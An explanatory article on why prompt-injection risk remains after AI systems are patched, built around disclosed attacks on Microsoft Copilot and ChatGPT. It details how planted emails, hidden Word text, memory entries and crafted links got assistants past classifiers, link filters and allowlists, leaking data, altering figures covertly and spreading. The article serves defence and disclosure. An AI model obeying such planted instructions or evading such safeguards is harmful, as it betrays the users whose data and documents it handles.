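# What Risk Remains After a Security Flaw in an AI System Is Patched

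## What does it mean to patch an AI system?

In computer security, a patch is a change that stops a known way of attacking a system. In an AI system, the change may be to the model, a filter around it, the application that connects it to other software, or that application's permissions. Some risk, which security specialists call residual risk, remains after a patch, and the amount depends heavily on the kind of attack. The main case here is prompt injection, a term dating from 2022 for an attack in which text that a model processes makes it follow the attacker's instructions. OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes rankings of software security risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications in August 2026, for the third time running, although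 recorded incidents were still relatively few.

### An assistant with access to email and files

An office assistant built on a large language model might take an employee's requests in ordinary English, read her email, search her company's files and send messages in her name. The model only produces text, so an application carries out these actions in a loop. The application sends the model a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request and a list of available functions. If the model outputs a tool call, which names a function and gives its inputs, such as a file search for "Q3 budget", the application runs the function, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again. An AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools is an agent. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, similarly defines an agent as software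 that prompts a model repeatedly, acts on the outputs and feeds the results back in.

When the assistant looks through the inbox, the loop puts an email from an unknown sender into the prompt, in the same block of text as the employee's request.

Prompt injection is direct when the employee herself types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants the instructions in content that the model will read for an innocent user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The person deceived is the recruiter, which fits NIST's observation that the victim of an indirect injection is often the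 system's own user.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the restrictions that the developer placed on the model's output. (This overlaps with direct prompt injection, where the user is also the attacker.) An employee who coaxes the office assistant into writing malware has jailbroken it, while a stranger whose email makes the assistant forward a contract has carried out an indirect prompt injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) draws the line a little differently. It defines injection as getting the text into the prompt, and jailbreaking as any later bypass of the model's safety limits, whoever wrote the text. It adds that the attacker may need no jailbreak if the planted text asks only for things the model would normally do. Forwarding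 a contract is routine work for an office assistant, so patching the assistant by training it to refuse dangerous requests does little against this attack.

### From planted text to harm

An attack on the office assistant runs like this:

1. The text enters. The attacker sends the employee an email that looks like ordinary business. Days later she asks about a project, and the assistant's search pulls the email into the prompt.
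2. The model obeys it. Its next output serves the attacker's instruction, alongside the employee's request or in place of it.
3. The assistant reads private data. It searches with the employee's access rights, so it can open whatever she can open.
4. Data leaves, or the assistant takes an action. It might send a file to an outside address, or delete a folder.

In the last step, the data must leave through an exit channel, which is any route out, such as an outgoing message, a link, or a request for an image.

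Researchers at Aim Security built a real attack of this kind against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a customer's email and documents. They named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from Aim's disclosure. Their account is useful because Copilot already had a safeguard at nearly every step.

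Microsoft ran a classifier over incoming content to catch injection attempts, but the attackers' email got past it by reading like a normal request to a human recipient. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attackers had to get the data out through a web address with the stolen data written into it. Whoever owns the server at that address sees the data as soon as a browser requests the page. Microsoft also had a filter that removed links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only links written inline and missed those with the address on a separate line. These two gaps were enough to leak data if the user clicked the link.

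To remove the need for a click, the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead of a link, since the chat window loads images automatically. The browser blocked this at first because a rule let it load images only from approved domains. But one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the researchers sent the data out through that service. The user saw at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on real victims.

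### Where a patch can go

A vendor can intervene at any point on this path. It can retrain the model to rank the system prompt and the user's request above anything in retrieved text, which NIST lists as a known mitigation. This defence covers every kind of content the model reads, but it is probabilistic, because training only lowers the odds that the model follows a planted instruction.

An input filter looks for planted instructions before the model reads them, as Copilot's classifier did, and an output filter removes risky material, such as links, from the answer. Filters are the easiest place to block a particular exploit because the developer can add whatever the filter missed. Reddy and Gujral describe such a change after EchoLeak, when Copilot began stripping the alternative link notation and embedded images from external content.

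The application's code determines which texts share a prompt and which tool calls run. A developer could keep outside email out of any prompt that contains internal files. Reddy and Gujral recommend this kind of separation and mention reports that Microsoft introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. With such limits, the assistant sometimes overlooks a relevant email. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a guide for developers, also suggests checking the order of tool calls and blocking risky sequences. For the office assistant, that might mean stopping any run in which it reads a stranger's email, searches the files and then writes to an outside address.

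Permissions limit what a deceived model can reach. Microsoft's guide advises giving an agent as few privileges as its task needs, for as short a time as possible, and asking the user to confirm risky actions. David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection. The rule is that while a model processes text from another party, its privileges drop to that party's level. Under this rule, the office assistant could not search company files while handling a stranger's email, because the stranger could not search them either.

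Finally, a patch can restrict the exit channel. The chat window could refuse all outside images, and the mail tool could refuse recipients outside the company. Microsoft (2025) lists blocking known data-theft methods among its defences and calls it deterministic, meaning that ordinary software enforces the rule whatever the model outputs. Deterministic rules can still fail, as the list of approved domains did in EchoLeak because of the domains it included.

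How many attacks a patch stops depends largely on where it is applied. Updating a filter to recognize one more link notation stops attacks that use that notation. Removing the office assistant's ability to write to outsiders stops every attack that needs an outgoing message, including those nobody has thought of yet, but the employee loses a feature she may want. It also does not protect her from a planted email that distorts the summary she reads, an attack that NIST also describes and that does not need a way to send data out.

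### Fixes on the vendor's servers

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft applied the patch there. Aim's researchers reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft began fixing it in the spring, and the full fix went live in May. The public advisory, released on June 11, rated the flaw critical and, as SecurityWeek reported, said customers did not need to do anything. Patching on the server has an advantage, since no customer can forget to install the update. But customers didn't learn about the flaw or the fix until weeks after the fix was in place.

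Copilot customers also could not inspect the patch. With open-source software, outsiders can compare the code before and after a patch. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021), written for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, does this for FreeType, a font library. It shows the check that FreeType's developers added after a 2014 report next to the version they needed in 2020, when attackers reached the same function by another route. Without code to compare, a Copilot customer can repeat the published attack to check that it fails, but must rely on what Microsoft chooses to disclose for anything else.

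Cloud companies used to disclose flaws in their services only when customers had to act, as Microsoft acknowledged in a statement quoted in TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025). In 2024 Microsoft began to publish entries for critical cloud flaws in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) confirms that it does so even when customers have no fix to apply. An entry records that a flaw existed and that the vendor dealt with it, but it need not explain how.

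### Exploits, variants and classes

An exploit is a specific, working way to attack a system, such as a planted email that makes an assistant put private data into an ordinary inline link. A variant is a changed exploit that relies on the same underlying weakness. For example, an attacker can make the attack work again by rewriting the link in the notation that the filter misses. A class of attack, such as prompt injection, includes all the exploits that rely on one underlying weakness. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), published when EchoLeak became public, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first of its kind. Willison's description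 is more informative about patching because it connects EchoLeak to earlier attacks.

The size of a class depends on which weakness defines it, and EchoLeak used several. Microsoft could end every leak through that Teams service by changing the service, but the model would still be just as likely to follow planted text.

NIST's *residual risk* glossary entry defines the term as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST report by Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), uses it somewhat more broadly for what remains after an organisation has documented and carried out its responses to the risk, which need not be technical safeguards. NIST's *Inherent Risk* entry defines the counterpart, inherent risk, as the risk an organisation would face if its management had taken no direct action to change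 it. For the office assistant, inherent risk is the risk from having full access to mail and files with no filter, no restricted permissions and no approved list.

The risk just before a patch is therefore usually residual risk rather than inherent risk. Copilot already had its classifier, its link filter and its list of approved domains when Aim's researchers broke through, so the risk customers faced in early 2025 was residual, and larger than they knew. The patch lowered that risk by an amount that depends on what exactly it stopped.

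### Three claims in a notice of a fix

"We have fixed the vulnerability" can mean that a specific exploit no longer works, that its variants also fail, or that no vulnerability of that class remains. Each claim is much stronger than the last and needs different evidence.

Developers can check a patch by running the original exploit again, and some patches fail even this test. Stone recounts that in 2019 Microsoft patched a flaw in Internet Explorer that attackers had already used, but the original demonstration still worked on the patched browser. Microsoft released a second patch that November. This check is less reliable for AI systems because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, so an exploit may fail once by chance even if the flaw remains.

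Stone calls a patch correct if it prevents all exploitation of the vulnerability, comprehensive if it applies the fix everywhere needed to cover the variants, and complete only if it does both. In her experience, vendors often fall short because they block the path shown in the demonstration but leave other paths to the same flaw open. Researchers detected 24 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) in use in 2020, and six were closely related to flaws that were already public. Some differed from an earlier exploit by only a line or two of code. These cases all involved conventional software, where an engineer can at least find the faulty line.

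Closing a class of vulnerabilities requires a change that removes the underlying weakness. Such a fix exists for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. David C explains that parameterised queries ensure the database never interprets the input as a command, however the attacker phrases it. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix so far, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore tells security teams to treat it as a residual risk that no product will fully remove.

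Vendors often describe their fixes more modestly than headlines do. Microsoft made the first claim for some reports of attempts to manipulate Copilot's recommendations, writing that in multiple cases the behaviours reported earlier "could no longer be reproduced" and that its protections continue to evolve. The filtering change for EchoLeak probably caught some variants as well, though Reddy and Gujral warn that encoded text or subtler phrasing could get past this kind of filtering. Microsoft does not make the third claim for prompt injection. In its guide, it tells developers to design their systems expecting some attacks to succeed.

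## Why does fixing one exploit leave similar attacks possible?

A patch that blocks one planted email usually does not fix the underlying weakness. David C's comparison with SQL injection, which developers can prevent completely, helps explain why.

### How a database keeps commands and data apart

SQL is the language in which applications send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. A careless developer builds the command by pasting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks:

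`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Lee'`

A program that puts a customer's name between single quotation marks in a SQL command works for Lee. O'Brien gets an error, because the database reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and the rest of the name as part of the command. An attacker does the same thing on purpose, typing a quotation mark followed by SQL that makes the database return everyone's orders.

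With a parameterised query, the developer writes the command with a placeholder:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The application sends the surname separately from the command. The database has already parsed the command, so it only compares the surname with the entries in one column. If an attacker types SQL, the database searches for a customer whose surname matches that text. Nothing a visitor types in that field can become a command, so the developer does not have to foresee particular attacks.

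### One stream of text

The office assistant's prompt has no equivalent of that question mark. The model receives the whole prompt, including the stranger's email, as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'" for the model to predict.

Developers can mark the email as data, for example by putting tags around it, and David C accepts that this makes injection harder. But the tags are part of the same sequence as the email. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that an attacker can write tags too, so that the email appears to end early and a message from the user appears to begin.

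An application can strip out forged tags, but the model may still misidentify who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measures this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. The researchers trained the probes to recognise roles by wrapping identical passages of web text in five different role tags, so the probes could not learn to rely on style. When a text's tag and style conflicted, the style had more influence on the role the model internally assigned to it, so planted text that sounded like another role gained that role's privileges. A correctly labelled email can therefore still pass for a request from the employee if it is written like one.

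### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem rather than as code injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its high privileges for them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other government agencies, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on a company's devices. An insider who isn't on the IT team asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

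In ordinary software, the deputy can prevent this by checking the permissions of whoever made the request instead of relying on its own. That would stop the insider, provided the application can identify who typed the message. It works less well against indirect prompt injection. When the office assistant outputs a tool call to search the company's files, the output depends on the whole prompt, including the stranger's email, and the call doesn't record whose instructions led to it. The application therefore checks the permissions of the employee using the assistant, who is allowed to search the files, and the check passes.

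This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A developer should assume that an injection can do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards, it may be a poor use for a language model. According to the agencies' guidance, a company may also be slow to notice when an attacker misuses an agent's access, because the audit logs show a trusted agent at work.

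### Rewording without limit

After an attack, the quickest patch is often to block the phrase the attacker used. David C warns against relying on lists of blocked phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A twenty-word instruction with three interchangeable choices for each word has about 3.5 billion versions (3 to the power of 20), even before the attacker changes the word order, switches language or puts the request inside a story.

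A trained classifier does better than a list because it can recognise wordings it has never seen. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), an article from the software company Red Hat, explains that developers use a smaller model as the filter to keep it fast, so attackers can hide an instruction in a puzzle or role-play that the main model can decode but the filter cannot. A filter as capable as the main model would avoid this problem but make every request slower and more expensive.

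*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument using time-lock puzzles, a kind of encryption that takes a known amount of computing time to open. If such puzzles are secure, an attacker can encrypt a harmful request so that the model has time to open it, but a much faster filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. The proof constructs a model for which this is true, so no fast filter can protect every possible model. A fast filter might still protect a particular model.

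Filters catch many attacks but miss some. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, criticizes products that advertise 95% detection, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewriting an email until it gets past the filter. But David C expects most attackers to need several tries, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack.

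### Which fixes close a whole route

Whether a planted email can steal data depends on what the system can do as well as on how the attacker words the email. The office assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. This combination, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta, was behind EchoLeak and its predecessors.

Willison lists fourteen cases reported between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. He writes that vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route attackers could use to get data out. Planted text could presumably still fool the models after these fixes. But if the chat window blocks outside images, it won't load one however an attacker rewords the email.

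The same test can be applied to possible changes to the office assistant:

| Change | What it stops | What an attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Block a phrase used in a planted email | Emails containing that phrase | The same instruction in other words |
| Strip one more link notation from answers | Leaks through that notation | Other notations, images or outgoing mail |
| Block all outside links and images in the chat window | Leaks through the chat window | Outgoing mail, or another tool that contacts outside servers |
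| Keep strangers' emails out of any prompt with access to company files | Theft of files by email | Instructions planted in a shared document |
| Remove every exit channel | Sending stolen data out | Deleting files or distorting a summary |

Blocking a phrase or a notation leaves the whole trifecta in place (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out), so the attacker only has to reword or reformat the attack. If all outside links and images are blocked, the attacker has to find another way to send data out. That is harder, though Aim's researchers did something similar in EchoLeak.

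Users can also undo a vendor's fix by connecting new tools, which many do through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging tools into models. Two tools that are each safe alone may complete the trifecta together, and Willison notes that no vendor can patch a combination the user assembled. A single tool can also complete it, as GitHub's official MCP server did. The server could read both private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and could publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

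The trifecta helps in assessing the risk of data theft but is of little use for other harm, such as a deleted folder. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports on a conference talk by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP. Fogel considers the trifecta a helpful way to limit damage but an incomplete defence, because researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of its elements. He also described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed.

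### Variants in ordinary software

Incomplete patches are common in conventional software too. Google's researchers have counted how many of the zero-day exploits detected in real attacks were variants of publicly known flaws. Stone counted six for 2020, a quarter of that year's total. Stone (2022) then found at least nine among the 18 detected in 2022 by mid-June, including four variants of zero-days that attackers had used the year before. For all of 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports 17 out of 41.

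The share rose from 25% to 41%, but Google suggests this may be because defenders became better at recognising variants rather than because patches became worse. The counts also leave out undetected attacks, but they do show that attackers often return to a flaw after its first patch.

This happened with Internet Explorer's old script engine. Its memory manager failed to track certain variables, so a malicious script could keep using memory that the engine had already freed. Between December 2018 and January 2020, defenders caught the same attackers exploiting four flaws of this kind, using the same method each time. After a patch fixed the handling of one untracked variable, the attackers moved on to another.

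Microsoft patched a flaw in a Windows printing component twice. The flaw let attackers make the component copy data to and from memory addresses of their choice. The first patch, in June 2020, changed how an attacker had to specify the addresses but left the unsafe copying in place. A fuller patch in January 2021 checks that every copy stays within the message the component has received. Like a parameterised query, this check applies to any input, including ones nobody has thought of.

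Engineers could write that rule because they could find the faulty operation and state exactly what it should be allowed to do. Nobody can yet identify the part of a language model that makes it treat an email as a command. Stone's comprehensive patch, applied everywhere the flaw occurs, requires finding all those places. The behaviour is also hard to separate from what makes the product useful. Models are valuable, as Willison says, because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but this also leads them to follow instructions from strangers.

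A complete fix also helps only where developers use it. David C recalls that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, before better defaults made it rare in websites. But *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, still found SQL and command injection common in business appliances connected to the web. Even if someone invented a parameterised prompt, many older assistants would probably remain exposed for years.

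### Could a complete fix exist?

David C says that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. This is a judgement about current models, and the fact that they only predict the next token does not prove it. Such a model could in principle learn to ignore every instruction in every email, but nobody could be sure that it had, whereas a parameterised query is safe by construction.

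Pant and colleagues try to prove the stronger claim that perfect prevention is impossible in models of the current design. They define a property called semantic-faithful control, which means that decisions such as whether to call a tool may depend on what an email means but not on how it is encoded. A request should lead to the same decision whether it is written in plain English or in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

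The argument has three steps:

1. A word starts with the same numerical representation whether it comes from the system prompt or an email, so the model has to infer its source. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible guess is wrong with probability ½(1 − d). Here d measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If d is 0.9, the guess is wrong 5% of the time.
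2. The model combines information from the whole prompt, so the email affects the computation that chooses tool calls.
3. A request can have an unlimited number of encodings, and training covers only some of them. Good behaviour on those cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

This supports the conclusion that training examples alone cannot prove that a model is safe. The paper also concludes that the model must fail on some encoding, but that does not follow, because a model might behave well on every encoding even if no one can prove it. The property is also an imperfect proxy for security, since a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however encoded, would satisfy it. In the paper's test of five known injection techniques, neither of the two small open models carried out the harmful request.

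*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a narrower result about wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. A developer might want a wrapper to treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. No wrapper can do all three if prompts vary gradually from safe to unsafe.

The proof uses a danger score that rises smoothly along such a series of prompts. A prompt counts as safe if its score is below a threshold. The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave a prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged, even though that prompt does not count as safe. That prompt is only marginally unsafe, but the paper also proves that clearly unsafe prompts get through if the score rises steeply enough past the threshold. The theorem does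 not cover a filter that rejects suspicious emails outright, because such a filter can treat two nearly identical emails differently. It also does not rule out protection from better training, changes to the model's architecture or checks on its output.

Pant and colleagues likewise exclude systems that enforce the boundary by design, for example by processing trusted and untrusted text separately or by letting outside software authorise tool calls. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds a partial boundary into the model. The application labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the numerical representation of every data token by 90 degrees before processing it. An attacker cannot forge this label by typing a tag. Without any training against attacks, the average attack success rate across the models tested fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and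 from 45% to 36% on another.

The rate did not reach zero, probably because the rotation marks where a token came from but does not force the model to act accordingly. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for, which seems generous, since the rotated tokens still enter the same computation as the instructions. Red Hat considers ASIDE promising but imperfect, and wrote in August 2026 that no foolproof method yet existed.

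Other designs, such as CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, put the boundary in ordinary software around the model. This software can enforce a rule such as "send no company files to outside addresses", whatever an email contains. Rules are harder to write when the user wants the email to have some influence. A surname never needs to act as a database command, so the shop loses nothing by making that impossible. But an employee may well tell her assistant to do whatever a client asks in an email. The assistant then has to take instructions from the email and judge which of them she would accept.

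## What happened after real flaws were patched?

Researchers who report flaws to Microsoft and OpenAI usually publish a timeline afterwards, with the date of each fix and sometimes the date a new attack worked. The most detailed timelines cover Copilot in Word, links in ChatGPT, and several attacks that began when a Copilot user clicked a link.

### Instructions that copied themselves between Word documents

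Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found a way to make Copilot for Word carry planted instructions from one document to the next. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a website she trusts, unaware that someone has broken into the site and hidden instructions in the file. She uses the analysis as a source for a financial report she drafts with Copilot. Copilot follows the hidden instructions, changes figures in her report and copies the instructions into it. When a colleague later uses her report as a source for his own, the same thing happens to his report.

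The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* explains that the text is hidden in white, eight-point type on a white page, and that Word removes colour and font size before it passes the document to the model. Copilot therefore reads text that the employee cannot see. The employee may not have to attach the file. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026), Copilot has a mode called Work IQ that searches the user's online storage for relevant material and can find the planted document there.

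Måløy's demonstration used two instructions. One was to halve every financial figure in a quarterly report. The other was to copy the hidden text into the new document and conceal it, under the pretext of tracking sources and keeping the page readable. Copilot followed both instructions without telling the user.

Måløy calls this a worm, the usual name for an attack that copies itself. An earlier experiment, Morris II, did something similar with email assistants, but Måløy believes his is among the first public demonstrations in a mainstream office product. Each new infection requires someone to draft or edit with Copilot while an infected file is in the prompt, according to The Next Web, so the worm spreads more slowly than its name suggests.

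Blocking outside links and images would also not stop this attack, because it doesn't have to send data out of the company. The damage is a wrong number in an internal report.

Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with videos, steps for reproducing it and the exact prompts he had used. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and released its first mitigation on 3 April, as part of a new editing feature called Edit with Copilot. On 9 April Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked in the new feature. The same day he changed the hidden text's task to manipulating financial figures, and the attack worked again. Microsoft opened a second case the next day. The halved figures that news articles later described therefore seem to come from the version of the attack that worked after the first fix.

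Microsoft has not disclosed how its first mitigation worked, but the protection was probably narrow, because a new task succeeded on the day Måløy tried it.

The second fix took about three months. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. On 15 July, Måløy got the attack to work, including the copying, with the even newer GPT-5.6.

A model upgrade is a broader fix than a filter for one prompt because it affects how Copilot treats every document. It is also a probabilistic defence, so one successful attack is little evidence of how much it helped. If the attack had worked nine times in ten before the upgrade and once in ten afterwards, most users who opened an infected document after the upgrade would have been spared, and Måløy could still have reported the next day that the attack worked. His result shows that the upgrade did not eliminate this class of attack,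 but the upgrade may still have made such attacks less likely to succeed.

### Publishing the attack without the prompt

Måløy originally gave Microsoft 90 days. He moved the publication date to 15 July at Microsoft's request, then allowed two more weeks for another attempt at a fix. He published on 28 July, 144 days after his first report. He could still reproduce the attack in his tests with every available mitigation in place.

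Måløy described the class of attack and how it spreads, but withheld the text that makes it work. He argues that people cannot protect themselves from a risk they don't know about, and that this attack spreads through document work that many organisations do every day. Keeping it secret would not have made them any safer, and would have kept them from making an informed decision.

An attacker might learn a great deal from the description alone. Måløy needed less than a day to replace a prompt that Microsoft had blocked, so a skilled attacker could probably write one too. Withholding the text mostly stops people who can only copy it. But skilled attackers already knew about white text and planted instructions, while many Copilot customers did not know that a colleague's report could contain them. The disclosure probably helped customers more than attackers, though it gave customers few ways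 to protect themselves. Måløy advises them to treat outside documents as untrusted, inspect source files before drafting, and check Copilot's output before sharing it, but he says no step a customer can take fully solves the problem.

In a more positive statement to The Register, which TechRadar reprinted, Microsoft said, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher." It added that it uses several layers of safeguards against this class of risk and keeps strengthening them. The statement is compatible with Måløy's account if "the findings" means the particular prompts he submitted, but a customer who read only its first sentence could easily conclude that the attack no longer worked.

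iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes two other Copilot flaws that Måløy reported in 2026 with better results. One let a malicious web page save an unwanted entry in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. Microsoft fixed it for every customer, with no action needed on their part. The other let outside emails manipulate Copilot in Outlook into, for example, changing meeting times in a daily summary or including internal material in a reply to the attacker. That fix works only if the customer's administrators have switched on a setting that labels email from external senders, so two companies using the same patched product can have different protection.

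Microsoft does not appear to have announced another fix for the Word attack since July, and Måløy does not appear to have published another test. The day after the disclosure, Willison (2026) wrote in *AI Worming through Word* that no mitigation covered the full class of attacks, and called this unsurprising.

### How ChatGPT leaked data through links it could not change

OpenAI's attempts to stop data theft from ChatGPT focused on how the data gets out. In February 2025 it launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that searches the web and, with permission, the user's email, then writes a long report. Researchers at Radware, a security company, sent a test inbox an email with instructions hidden in tiny or white text. When the user asked Deep Research to search the inbox, it read the email, collected personal data and opened a web address with the data attached. Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports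 that the attack worked in every test.

In the ShadowLeak attack, the request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's browser, so a company that monitored all traffic on its own network would not have seen it. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

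Attacks of this type relied on ChatGPT adding the stolen data to the end of an address supplied by the attacker. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open links only exactly as it received them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, ChatGPT then refused to add anything to a link, even when explicitly instructed to.

Zvika Babo, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, found a way around the rule, which Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes. The attacker's email contains a list of complete links, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The planted instructions have ChatGPT spell out the stolen text by opening the matching links in order. This doesn't break the rule because ChatGPT never changes a link, and the attacker can work out the text from the requests that reach their server.

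The researchers made a separate set of links for each position in the text to keep the characters in order. A block of *b* characters needs 26 × *b* links for letters and 10 × *b* for digits, so a ten-character block needs 360 links, plus any for spaces.

OpenAI's rule stopped ChatGPT from writing data into links, but it could not have been enough to stop the attack because the planted email could still influence which link ChatGPT picked. Each pick from a list of *n* links gives the attacker up to log₂(*n*) bits of information. With 37 links, that is about 5.2 bits, enough for one character. With only two links, it is one bit, which makes the attack slow but still possible.

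Before OpenAI's rule, one request could carry a whole paragraph, but afterwards the attacker needed a separate request for every character. A 2,000-character email would take 2,000 requests, which should be much easier to notice, though a six-digit login code would still take only six.

### Memory, and a stricter rule for links

Babo also found a way to make the theft continue. ChatGPT can store facts about a user in memory across chats, and it can connect to services such as Gmail through its Connectors feature. OpenAI had foreseen that an attacker might combine the two, so ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, and it could not open an attacker's links from memory at all.

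The first restriction worked in only one direction, so ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector. The researchers hid instructions in a file that, when a user shared it, made ChatGPT save two rules to memory. One was to look up a particular email from the attacker before answering any message and follow the instructions in it. The other was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Because the links were in the email rather than in memory, the attack also got around the second restriction. After the user shared the file once, ChatGPT would leak data in every later conversation.

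The researchers also had ChatGPT send them addresses from the victim's inbox, so their server could email the same attack to those people. Unlike Måløy's worm, this one needs a server to send the copies, and a defender could block that server.

Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025. Three days later it sent an improved version of the attack, which it said worked every time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Radware did not explain in its timeline what the fix changed.

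OpenAI has since described stricter controls against leaks through web addresses in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026). The security researcher Johann Rehberger explains the main control in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on his blog Embrace The Red. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT can open these addresses freely but treats a newly created one as unsafe.

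Checking whether a link is on a list of public addresses is a better test than checking whether ChatGPT changed it, because a link that an attacker prepared for one victim is unlikely to be on the list, even if ChatGPT copies it exactly. OpenAI also describes a safeguard called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when a link would pass on information from the conversation. When it does, ChatGPT either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

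It is unclear whether the address check was the December fix, because Rehberger dates the check to around August 2025, before Radware reported ZombieAgent. OpenAI may have extended it to more parts of ChatGPT in December, or changed something else. Rehberger concludes that the problem is not solved but that attacks have become more complex. That seems right, since a model that can choose among public addresses can still, in principle, send a signal by its choice.

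### Three attacks that began with a click

Many AI assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so a link can open the assistant with the question already filled in. In some products, the assistant answers immediately. This is convenient for shortcuts on a company's intranet, but it also lets a stranger write a prompt that runs in the account of whoever clicks the link.

With this entry point, unlike with a planted email, the application puts the attacker's text where the user's own request would go, so training a model to rank the user's request above retrieved text cannot help.

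Varonis, a data-security company, used links of this kind in three attacks on Microsoft's assistants. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes one on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from a web address before opening it, but the safeguard checked only the first request. When the researchers had Copilot do everything twice, it removed a secret phrase on the first attempt and sent it on the second. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, each based on what Copilot had already revealed, so inspecting the original link would not have shown what the attacker took. The exchange continued even if the user closed the tab.

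Microsoft received the report on Reprompt in August 2025 and patched the flaw in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Taler wrote that the flaw did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

A similar link did work on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which surprised the researchers because they expected stronger safeguards there. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains how they combined the link with two older types of web flaw. Copilot wrote an image into its answer, and the image's address contained data from the user's mailbox. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.

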